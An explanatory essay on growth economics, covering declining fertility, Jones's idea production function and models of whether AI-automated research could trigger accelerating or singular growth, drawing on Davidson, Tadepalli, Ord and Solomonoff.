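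The average woman had about four children in the mid-1970s and has about 2.2 now, according to the demographer Frank Swiaczny in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. That is close to the replacement level, at which each generation is just large enough to replace its parents. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the world probably dropped below that level in 2026. They examined 236 countries and territories and found fertility falling in 219 of them, with no sign of levelling off in any, according to APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, a Russian news report on their work. They expect the world's population to peak at about 9 billion by 2056, while the United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

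In the 20th century, the gains from better technology went into higher incomes instead of more people, and as people grew richer they had fewer children. Output still grew, but that growth no longer led to more potential inventors.

Population growth could not have kept accelerating anyway. If every woman had eight children who survived, and a generation took 25 years, the population would grow by about 5.5 per cent a year. On von Foerster's curve, it would have been growing that fast by about 2009 and twice as fast by 2018. Yakovenko similarly argues that hyperbolic growth breaks down once the time it takes to grow is comparable to a human lifetime.

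### What steady growth requires

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that shows what happens to technology when population no longer responds to it:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

This is the idea production function from the discussion of Kremer, with both sides multiplied by A.

- dA/dt is the amount by which technology improves in a year.
- δ is a constant that sets how productive research is in general.
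- L^λ is the effect of research labour. If λ is 0.5, for example, twice as many researchers make only about 1.4 times as much progress.
- A^(1−β) is the effect of what people have already discovered. If β is 0, better technology speeds up research in proportion. If β is 1, the two effects of past discoveries cancel out, and the same researchers add the same amount each year. Above 1, they add less and less.

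Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ / A^β. This stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. When research labour grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn. When technology grows at a rate g, the bottom grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

g = λn/β

Suppose λ is 1, β is 2 and the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year. Technology growth should then settle at 4/2 = 2 per cent a year. If technology is growing at 3 per cent, the bottom of the fraction rises by 6 per cent and the top by only 4, so growth slows to about 2.94 per cent the next year and gradually falls to 2. If it is growing at 1 per cent, the bottom rises by only 2 per cent and growth picks up. Halving the growth rate of the number of researchers eventually halves the growth rate of technology.

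The same equation produced acceleration in Kremer's model because n rose with technology, and only a β of at least three times λ could have prevented it. Once population stops responding to technology, any β above zero is enough to end the acceleration.

Technology could keep advancing at a steady pace for decades after population growth began to slow, because research labour need not grow in line with population. Rich countries moved a larger share of their workers into research and kept people in education for longer. Neither the share of workers in research nor the time spent in education can rise for ever. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights a rough calculation by Jones that attributes about 1.7 percentage points of the 2 per cent annual growth in the United States since the 1950s to temporary sources like these. If that is right, only about 0.3 points came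 from sources that could last.

### How much harder ideas have become

The formula depends heavily on β. If β were zero, as in several models from around 1990, a larger research workforce would permanently raise the growth rate, and a steadily expanding one would keep raising it even without Kremer's loop.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. For decades chipmakers doubled the density of their chips about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the estimated number of researchers has risen about 23-fold since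 the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen about 41-fold, halving roughly every 13 years.

These figures give a rough value for β if λ is 1. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year and the number of researchers working on it by about 7 per cent, so β is about 7/35, or 0.2. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year while technology improved by less than 2 per cent, which puts β near 3. At these values, doubling chip density makes the next percentage gain about 15 per cent harder to get, while doubling the economy's overall level of technology makes it about eight times harder.

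Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on an earlier version of the paper, questions whether "harder" is the right word, because the measure takes constant percentage growth as its standard. This is a real problem for the chip figures. A chip researcher today adds far more density in absolute terms than one did in 1971, and looks less productive only because each percentage point of growth is now a much larger absolute gain. The economy-wide result still holds, because with β near 3, every doubling of technology cuts even the absolute gain per researcher to about a quarter.

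The finding doesn't seem to be limited to the United States, since the blog Nintil cites a follow-up in which Böing and Hünermund reached the same conclusion elsewhere.

A β of 3 is also a problem for the older story, because at about that level Kremer's loop would have produced steady growth instead of acceleration. An estimate from modern America is weak evidence about Neolithic farmers, and the threshold depends on how important land is assumed to be. But if ideas had always become harder to find this quickly, population growth alone could hardly have caused thousands of years of acceleration.

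### A shrinking population

When n is zero, the formula gives zero long-run growth. Technology still improves, but more and more slowly. In the earlier example, with growth starting at 2 per cent a year but the number of researchers now fixed, technology would take 75 years to double and another 300 to double again.

The outlook is worse if the number of researchers shrinks. If it fell by 1 per cent a year, technology would never exceed about 2.2 times its starting level. Jones (2022) examines this possibility in *The End of Economic Growth?*. Most growth models assume a constant or growing population, but women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average. If that became true of the whole world permanently, living standards would stagnate while the population vanished. Jones also finds that a society can remain trapped on this path even with the best policy, if it adopts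 that policy too late.

The economist Sam Kortum was less troubled. In his comments on the paper, *The End of Economic Growth?* (Kortum 2022), he found it wistful to imagine the last million people on Earth, but wasn't sure he cared if they were "only 2.7 times richer than us". At a decline of 1 per cent a year, the population would take about 900 years to fall from 8 billion to a million, and a forecast over 900 years has to assume that birth rates never recover. More important here, growth would weaken long before the population got that small, unless countries found more researchers among the people they have. Jones has pointed to a large reserve of talented people whom poverty in China and India, and barriers to women, have kept out of research.

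### A lull, an end or a pause

The slowdown of the past sixty years might be noise around a long-run trend of accelerating human progress. *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (Nielsen 2015) finds three stretches of hyperbolic growth and two earlier interruptions, from 500 BC to AD 500 and from 1200 to 1400, each followed by a return to hyperbolic growth. The decades since 1950 look short compared with a thousand-year interruption, and Roodman's random histories contain many slow spells.

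This is the hardest of the three possibilities to defend. In Kremer's and Roodman's models, growth recovers from a plague or a war because the survivors can still turn extra output into more people or more ideas. Now births have fallen without any such disaster, and they have fallen furthest where people are richest. More output won't restore population growth unless that relationship reverses. (Nielsen himself calls the current trajectory unknown, and his dates for the earlier interruptions rest on the same poor data that Garfinkel criticised.)

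If acceleration has ended for good, the claim that human progress accelerates until AI takes over is true only up to about 1960. AI would then take over from people whose progress was at best steady, and due to slow down. The economist Robert Gordon goes further and predicts "the end of growth". *Draft for comment*, an essay on the Bloom paper, points out that ideas getting harder to find isn't enough to establish this. In Jones's formula, growth continues at λn/β as long as research labour keeps expanding. Growth would end if ideas kept getting harder to find and the research workforce stopped growing.

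The remaining possibility is that acceleration has paused and will resume if something replaces population in the feedback loop. A pause fits the record since 1960 as well as a permanent end does, because the two differ only in what happens next. In Jones's equation, L stands for research labour, and that labour does not have to come from births. A replacement would have to do research, and people would have to be able to use extra output to make more of it, as farmers once used extra food to raise more children. AI is the obvious candidate. On this view, human-driven acceleration stopped decades before any handoff, and AI would restart it.

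## How could AI researchers make growth speed up again?

In Kremer's model, more food supported more people, who had more ideas. Spending more money today doesn't add researchers in the same way, because a new researcher takes 25 years or more to raise and educate, and a laboratory that doubles its payroll mostly hires people away from other laboratories. But a laboratory can buy compute, the computing power available to train, run or experiment on AI systems. If an AI system can do a researcher's job, the laboratory can add research labour about as fast as it can buy chips.

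Better software also adds research labour, even without new chips, because the same chips can run more or faster AI researchers, who can then improve the software again. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides this loop into two parts: AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce builds AI systems that enlarge it further. Earlier tools, such as software for designing chips, also fed back into research, but they didn't add to the number of researchers.

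### The loop as an equation

The idea production function from the last section was

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Let A now stand for software efficiency, the amount of research that AI systems can do with one unit of compute, and let C be the compute a laboratory uses to run them. If AI does all the research, then

L = C × A

Doubling the compute doubles the workforce, and so does doubling the efficiency of the software. Putting this into the idea production function gives

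dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The last exponent includes λ because better software means more researchers, and −β because ideas get harder to find. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). If compute stays fixed, the growth rate rises as software improves when λ is greater than β, and falls when λ is smaller. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses the same threshold to separate hyperbolic growth from slower growth.

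Growth can speed up again under the same law of discovery, with the same values of δ, λ and β as when people did the research, because L rises with A again, as it did before births stopped responding to output. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows if β is above zero, but with AI researchers on a fixed number of chips, it slows only if β is greater than λ.

The new loop is weaker than Kremer's in one respect. Making software 1 per cent more efficient supplies only 1 per cent more research labour, whereas a similar improvement in farming supplied about 3 per cent more. But the new workers are available as soon as the software is ready, while the people in Kremer's loop had to grow up first.

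Suppose software efficiency is growing at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, roughly tripling each year, when AI takes over the research. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses about that figure for recent progress in AI algorithms. Suppose also that λ is 0.75, so that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

If β is 0.5, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.25. The first doubling takes about 7 months, and each later one takes 16 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to about 3.6 years, at which point the formula reaches infinity. If β is 1, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.25). The first doubling takes a little over 8 months, and each later one takes 19 per cent longer than the one before. The table also includes β = 0.75, which equals λ and gives exponential growth.

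| Software efficiency (starting from 1) | Years if β = 0.5 | Years if β = 0.75 | Years if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 111 |

By the time the β = 0.5 formula reaches infinity, software on the β = 1 path is 16 times as efficient as at the start. Yet the two paths reach their first doubling less than six weeks apart, so a laboratory's early progress would barely show which path it was on.

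Laboratories would also keep buying chips. If compute grows at a steady rate n, and β is greater than λ, software progress settles at a rate of λn/(β − λ). With λ = 0.75 and β = 1, that is three times the growth rate of compute. If compute doubled every year, software efficiency would eventually rise eightfold a year, whereas a human workforce that doubled every year would raise it only 1.7-fold a year. So progress could become much faster even if the loop is too weak to keep accelerating on its own.

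*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a similar test, comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In that model, the switch to self-amplifying progress depends on the feedback loop and need not happen at any particular level of AI capability. When organisations share their improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is. That would still be an explosion, but it fits Hanson's picture of innovation better than Bostrom's lone project.

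### What it takes in a whole economy

The equation above describes AI laboratories, but Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out when automation would make growth explode across a whole economy. In what they call a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

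A Type I explosion doesn't require AI to do any research. Suppose machines do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, while people continue to improve technology at a steady rate. Each improvement lets the machines multiply faster, so the economy's growth rate keeps rising.

If machines do all the research and people make the goods, then dA/dt = K × A^(1−β), where K is the stock of machines. Better technology lets people produce more, and they invest part of the extra output in more machines, so K rises as A does. This leads to a Type II explosion if β is below 1. The threshold is the same as in the AI laboratory when λ is 1, although there the extra research labour came from better software getting more work out of each chip, not from adding machines.

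Partial automation can be enough if tasks can stand in for one another reasonably well. Suppose machines do a share a of the tasks in production and a share b of the tasks in research. In the simplest version of the model, growth explodes if

1/(1 − a) × b/β > 1

The first part is the percentage by which the stock of machines eventually rises when technology improves by 1 per cent and people reinvest the proceeds. The second is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when there are 1 per cent more machines. If their product is above 1, a 1 per cent improvement in technology leads to a further improvement of more than 1 per cent. If machines do half the tasks in both places and β is 0.5, the product is 2, and the economy heads for a singularity even though humans still do half the work.

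The answer is very different if β is about 3, as Bloom's figures imply for the American economy. If machines do a third of production, roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, the product would be 1.5 × 1/3, or 0.5, even if AI did all the research. Even then, growth would explode only if machines did more than two-thirds of production. On those numbers, a complete handoff of research would raise output but would not by itself make the whole economy's growth speed up again.

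β might be lower for AI than it has been for people. One reason ideas get harder to find is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything. Aghion and colleagues think an AI might avoid this problem because it can absorb far more knowledge than a person. Another reason is that people find the easy ideas first. They write that AI may be better at finding ideas, but that it wouldn't change which ideas there are to find.

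The condition changes if some research tasks are weak links, meaning slow steps that limit overall progress because faster steps cannot replace them. In that case, automating a fixed set of tasks gives progress a one-off lift, after which the remaining human tasks limit its speed. But AI could keep taking over more tasks. If 1,000 researchers each handle one of 1,000 tasks, there are two people for each remaining task once AI can do half of them, and four once it can do three-quarters. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the number of people per remaining task grows exponentially even though the number of researchers stays the same. In Jones's formula, this has the same effect as a growing research workforce, so it could keep growth steady with a constant population, and perhaps with a shrinking one.

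(Aghion and colleagues also consider a superintelligence that improves itself first and turns to the economy later. Output then explodes only if it can radically improve physical work as well as thinking.)

### Are the returns to software research high enough?

Everything in the fixed-compute case depends on whether λ is greater than β. It is difficult to measure either one separately, but the last section's formula for steady growth, g = λn/β, can be turned round to give

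λ/β = g/n

This ratio is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If efficiency doubles twice while research effort doubles once, the ratio is 2. When AI does the research, a ratio above 1 means each doubling of the workforce more than doubles efficiency, which then more than doubles the workforce again.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this ratio from past progress in several areas of AI. For each area, they divided how quickly efficiency had doubled by how quickly research inputs had grown. The estimates run from about 1 to 4, so they concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. They relied heavily on earlier estimates by Besiroglu and others, and the Forethought study *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion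 be* acknowledges that its own figures do too.

Other results from the same method lie on both sides of 1. A study of computer chess, where researchers can measure how much computing a program needs to reach a given standard of play, gave 0.83. Two studies of computer vision gave 1.2 and about 1.3, and one of language models gave 1.9. The ranges are wide. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 has a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which covers both a rapid explosion and a steady slowdown.

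The ratio may also be unreliable. Laboratories' compute grew along with their staff, so if larger experiments produced part of the progress, dividing by the growth in staff gives the researchers too much credit. AI researchers working with fixed compute wouldn't have that advantage. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree so much mainly because existing work has used flawed data and models. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes inferring from past growth rates as the conventional approach and questions how well research can be divided among many workers at once. A value of λ measured on teams that grew over years may be too high for a workforce that grows a hundredfold in months, since many of the new AI researchers might try the same ideas.

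Eth and Davidson looked at two further obstacles: the months it takes to train an AI system from scratch and the cost of experiments. They thought researchers might find ways round both. But the ratio is the more basic problem, because when it is below 1, the loop fades even with instant training and free experiments.

### Chips and the factories that make them

Software is only part of what makes AI better. Davidson and colleagues describe three loops that AI could take over:

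- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the adjustments that developers make to a system after its main training.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that chip factories use. The same factories then turn out better chips.
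- In the chip production loop, robots build and run the factories, and mine and transport the materials for them. This increases the number of chips.

The table gives the main delay in each loop and the odds that progress would accelerate once AI had taken it over.

| Loop | Main delay | Odds of acceleration from this loop alone | Odds together with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new AI system | 50% | |
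| Chip technology | Many months to produce the new chips in quantity | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% |

The odds are the researchers' own judgements, which they call very rough, and the odds don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and war. The figure for software is based on the ratios described above. The history of chips is more encouraging, since each doubling of research inputs has led to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Bloom's chip figures also give a ratio of 5, since they put β near 0.2 when λ is 1. The ratio for AI's contribution alone would be lower, because AI supplies only the thinking, and chip research also needs equipment and materials.

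Chip production needs hardly any discoveries. If robots can build everything that goes into a robot or a chip factory, twice as many robots can build new ones twice as fast. Even a small improvement in their design would then make growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could slow this down, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

The loops with the best odds are therefore also the slowest, and they would probably start last. Software research is done on computers, and AI companies can collect data on their own staff's work to train AI systems to do it. Chip researchers often pass on their skills from master to apprentice, outside the AI companies, and have to test their ideas in the physical world. Robotics has been one of the slower fields of AI.

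If the software loop is too weak, only the most sudden kind of explosion is ruled out. Davidson and colleagues consider a gradual scenario plausible, in which growth in AI starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and accelerates as chip design and production become part of the feedback loop. In a bumpier scenario, software efficiency rises about a thousandfold, then stalls until hardware improves. In the fastest scenario, it rises a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI systems also shorten the delays in making chips. They think a takeoff within hours or days, which Bostrom allowed for, is very unlikely because training a new system takes months and compute is limited.

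Replacing people with AI in any of these loops would also cause a one-off speed-up at the start, which could be twofold or a hundredfold.

### A network of research fields

Each loop could help the others, and income from AI could pay for more research in all of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in a single growth model. The model links several research sectors in a network, where research and automation in one sector can each make research in the others more productive. Ideas in the model get harder to find as technology improves, as in Jones's models.

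Automating research strengthens two kinds of feedback in this economy. Through technological feedback, an advance in one sector speeds up research in others, and the resulting advances speed up research in the first. Through economic feedback, better technology raises output, and the extra output funds more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single sector could do so alone.

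A simple case with two sectors shows why. Suppose AI systems do both software research and chip design. Let A be software efficiency and H the computing power of each chip. If the number of chips is fixed, research labour is proportional to A × H. Suppose also that λ is 0.6 and β is 1 in both fields.

If only software improves, its growth rate is proportional to A^0.6/A, or A^(−0.4), and falls by about a quarter with every doubling of A. Chip design alone would slow down in the same way. But if A and H rise together, research labour is proportional to A², and the growth rate in each field is proportional to A^1.2/A, or A^0.2. Growth in both fields then accelerates, with the rate rising by about 15 per cent with every doubling, provided that factories can replace the old chips quickly.

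Economic feedback can also make growth speed up again. In the earlier example with λ = 0.75 and β = 1, software progress slowed down because compute was fixed. If the laboratory instead spends revenue from better software on chips, progress speeds up as long as every 1 per cent improvement in software leads to more than a third of 1 per cent more compute. Nobody has measured this response well, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the acceleration condition with economic feedback as future work.

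Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, AI did all of the software research but only 5 per cent of the research in the other sectors, and the model economy reached a singularity within six years.

The simulation takes complete automation of software research as an input, so it doesn't predict when that will happen. Its result also assumes that the relationship between research and progress in recent data holds for a workforce far larger than any in those data, and that extra output goes into research fast enough to matter. Weak links don't overturn the result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough, but that is another assumption.

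The published ratios suggest why only five per cent automation could have such an effect. If software research alone is close to the threshold, a little help from chip design or higher output could be enough to cross it. The result would then also be fragile, because slightly worse returns to software research would leave much more for the other sectors to make up.

### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI

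The equation L = C × A measures AI labour in a single unit, so software that halves the cost of running AI researchers has the same effect as software that makes each of them twice as good. Tadepalli (2026), who works at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, rejects this usual assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He points out that it implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

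His model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI can do per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, which includes doing them better as well as with less compute.

Suppose research consists of ten equally important tasks and AI can do six of them. If AI becomes a hundred times as efficient, it will soon do more than enough work on those six, but progress will be limited by how quickly people do the other four. If AI instead learns to do nine of the tasks without becoming more efficient, people can concentrate on the tenth, but the laboratory has to spread the same compute over nine tasks instead of six. Automating more tasks helps for a while, but progress then slows for the same reason that it slows with a fixed number of human researchers.

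Self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up even with fixed compute and human labour, therefore requires two conditions:

λη > β

λμ > (1 − σ)β

Here A is the general level of AI technology. When A improves by 1 per cent, AI gets η per cent more efficient and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. When σ is zero, no substitution is possible and the second condition is hardest to meet. The first condition is the earlier rule that λ must exceed β, adjusted for how much of the improvement goes into efficiency.

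In Tadepalli's model, the human share of research tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and progress can still accelerate without limit if the share shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli can use the speed of automation, for which there are some data, whereas Eth and Davidson start from complete automation, which nobody has yet observed.

To estimate the return to efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff at frontier AI companies. Efficiency grew at about 0.92 a year and staff at about 0.86, both as continuous rates, so the ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. Its 95 per cent range is 0.45 to 2.52. The most relevant of the four estimates behind the 0.92 tracks the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. On its own, it gives 1.17 a year,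 which would raise the ratio to about 1.4. But it covers only a few models over a short period, so he combines it with three estimates of how fast the compute needed for training has fallen.

The capability estimate starts from work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. To convert it into the share of research that AI can do, Tadepalli uses the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. Those lengths imply that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. He credits 46 per cent of the growth in the horizon to better software and the rest to more compute. The resulting return to capability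 is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

METR's task lengths are a weak basis for that calculation because they come from the tasks METR chose for its tests, and researchers also work on much longer ones. If long projects make up more of real research than of the test suite, AI is taking over the remaining work more slowly than Tadepalli calculates. Even with the least favourable task distribution in his range, though, the capability return would be about 1.4 if his other figures stayed at baseline.

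Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. In another 37 per cent, only capability grew fast enough, and in 7 per cent, only efficiency did. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose, and his model leaves out any shortage of compute for training and experiments.

He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency gives the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. The amount of work each chip can do is more likely to determine whether progress keeps accelerating than the length of the tasks AI can do, though task length gets more attention. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. Estimates of that growth rate differ by a factor of ten.

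## After the handoff, would growth head for infinity or settle at a faster pace?

In the last section's models, AI research that keeps speeding up reaches infinity within a few years. Ord argues in his August 2026 paper that this result depends heavily on how economists write the equations. They raise the level of technology to a power, which rules out growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. They also treat improvement as continuous, although every new AI system takes time to build. When Ord changes both, growth can still speed up enormously, but a singularity becomes much harder to reach.

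### How long the climb takes

Ord replaces A^r with any rule at all for how the speed of progress depends on the level of technology, and writes it as dA/dt = f(A). The time needed for a small rise in A is the size of the rise divided by the speed. Adding up these times, from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity, gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, A reaches infinity at t*. If it is infinite, A goes on growing for ever but has a finite value at every date. Ord calls this test the blow-up condition. (The speed must also stay above zero all the way up, or growth stops.)

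The test is easier to follow if we split the climb into doublings and ask how long each one takes.

| Rule for dA/dt | Time for the nth doubling | Time for all the doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | always the same | infinite | exponential |
| A × log(A) | shrinks roughly as 1/n | infinite | double exponential |
| A × log(A)² | shrinks roughly as 1/n² | finite | singularity |
| A² | halves each time | finite | singularity |

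If A increases at a rate proportional to A × log(A), its logarithm grows exponentially, so A itself grows doubly exponentially. Suppose A starts at 10 and its logarithm doubles every ten years. A will be 100 after ten years, 10,000 after twenty, 100 million after thirty and 10^16 after forty. A keeps growing faster, but it is still finite at any date.

Kurzweil preferred this form. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and others, he argued that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value grows as n × log(n). AI researchers might work the same way if each one learns a little from the others. He also found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), Anders Sandberg pointed out a weakness in Kurzweil's earlier derivation of double-exponential growth, which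 assumes that computing resources grow at a steady rate regardless of knowledge. If better knowledge also increased those resources, as it might in a laboratory that sells what its AI can do, the model would again produce a singularity. Ord considers A × log(A) plausible but fragile, because duplicated work or harder ideas could push growth out of this narrow range.

This makes measurements less useful than the last section's thresholds suggest. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in A made progress 1.25 per cent faster, and the formula ended in a singularity. If progress instead follows A × log(A), the same rise also makes it 1.25 per cent faster when A is about 55, but only 1.07 per cent faster by the time A reaches a million, and there is no singularity. A laboratory that measured its returns near A = 55 could not tell the two formulas apart. Ord concludes that strong returns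 over some range are only limited evidence for an explosion, because the test depends on the curve all the way to infinity.

### Why rounds matter

In practice AI improves AI in rounds. A system helps design its successor, which the laboratory must train and test before it can start work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker 30 metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, so the volume rises in steps, though they are so short that people often don't hear them. Rounds of AI research can last months or years, which is too long to ignore.

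Suppose dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years. With continuous improvement, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the laboratory can instead use its improvements only at the end of each year, when A rises by A², then A is 2 after one year and 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after the next four. The doubling time keeps falling (A doubles more than five times in the fourth year), but A remains finite.

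A more generous rule would produce larger numbers, but they would still be finite. If the generation time is fixed, or shrinks but never falls below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so growth cannot reach a singularity however large the gains are.

To reach infinity, the rounds themselves have to become shorter and shorter. Ord's theorem sets two conditions, and a singularity requires both:

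- The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps.
- The gains must add up to more than any finite amount. If they shrink too quickly, A approaches a limit, however many rounds there are.

Rounds of 1 year, ½, ¼ and so on meet the Zeno condition because they add up to 2 years, but rounds of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on don't, because their total grows without limit. The condition on gains is much easier to meet. Adding the same amount in every round is enough, and so is adding 1, then ½, then ⅓, and so on.

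The theorem is about where a curve ends, and we can infer little from it about how fast the curve rises before then. Ord gives two extreme examples. In one, the rounds take 1 year, ½, ⅓ and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it passes 2,000 within two years and has more than 600 digits one round later. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter than in the first example, and adds only 1/n to A. That process reaches infinity after about a century, but A takes 17 years and 100 million rounds to get from 1 to 20.

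### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, described a feedback loop in which each round could be shorter than the last. In Ord's simplified version, AI systems make computers faster and run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of speed takes 2 years. The AI systems then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that 6 months, and so on. The doubling times add up to 4 years, at which point computers are infinitely fast.

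Now suppose no doubling can take less than a month, because it takes at least that long to make and install new chips. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1½ months, or 46½ months in all, and make computers 32 times as fast. The sixth would have taken about three weeks, but with the limit it takes a month, as does every later one, so growth is exponential from then on.

The table repeats the calculation with other minimum times.

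| Shortest possible doubling | Speed when doublings stop getting shorter | Speed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 32 times | 262,144 times |
| 1 day | 1,024 times | more than 10^100 times |

Any of these minimum times removes the infinity, but the results after five years differ enormously. The last figure is physically unrealistic, because with a minimum of one day, computers would reach hardware limits long before the fifth year. The minimum length of a round therefore matters a great deal, and Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI laboratories to report their current generation times.

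In his own calculation, Solomonoff assumed that human computer scientists would keep working while a laboratory added artificial ones as fast as its budget allowed. The cost of computing halved every four years at first, and faster as the combined workforce grew. If a year's budget could buy as much AI labour as the whole human field supplied, the equation reached infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it took 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it took 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

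Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are about to fail, and he thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper. Its cost had kept falling only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He saw several new technologies coming that could reduce the cost by several more powers of ten, but beyond those he had only faith, based on past progress. He did think it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

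The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote an equation for the handoff. In it, people add to the world's knowledge at a steady rate, computers add to it in proportion to their speed, and each addition multiplies that speed. If people alone would have doubled the speed of computers every two years, then computers do about 3 per cent of the work ten years before the singularity, a quarter of it four years before, and half of it two years before. Under this equation, anyone who waited for AI to do most of the research before taking the prospect of a singularity seriously would have less than two years left.

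Moravec called one of his assumptions surely too optimistic, because new knowledge often replaces old knowledge instead of multiplying its effect. He tried weaker versions and still got a singularity even when computer speed grew only as the square of knowledge. When speed grew in proportion to knowledge, growth was exponential. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) narrows down the threshold between these two outcomes.

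With this refinement, speed doesn't have to double each round for the total time to be finite. Suppose the first round takes 2 years. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 6 months, 2⅔ months and so on, and they add up to about 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, the total has no limit. Ord puts the exact threshold just above n × log(n) × log(log(n)), and so on through further logarithms. But this applies only if machine speed alone determines how long a round takes, which is the hardest assumption to believe for chips.

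### From one steady pace to another

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that might improve AI vary a lot in length. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, developing a better way to train a model takes months, and AI can rewrite some of the software around a model in seconds. Research by AI might shorten any of these loops considerably, but each probably has a minimum length.

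If each round improves A by the same percentage, this leads to a curve with four phases.

1. People do the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, and the generation time falls. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. A grows exponentially again, at a much faster machine pace.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

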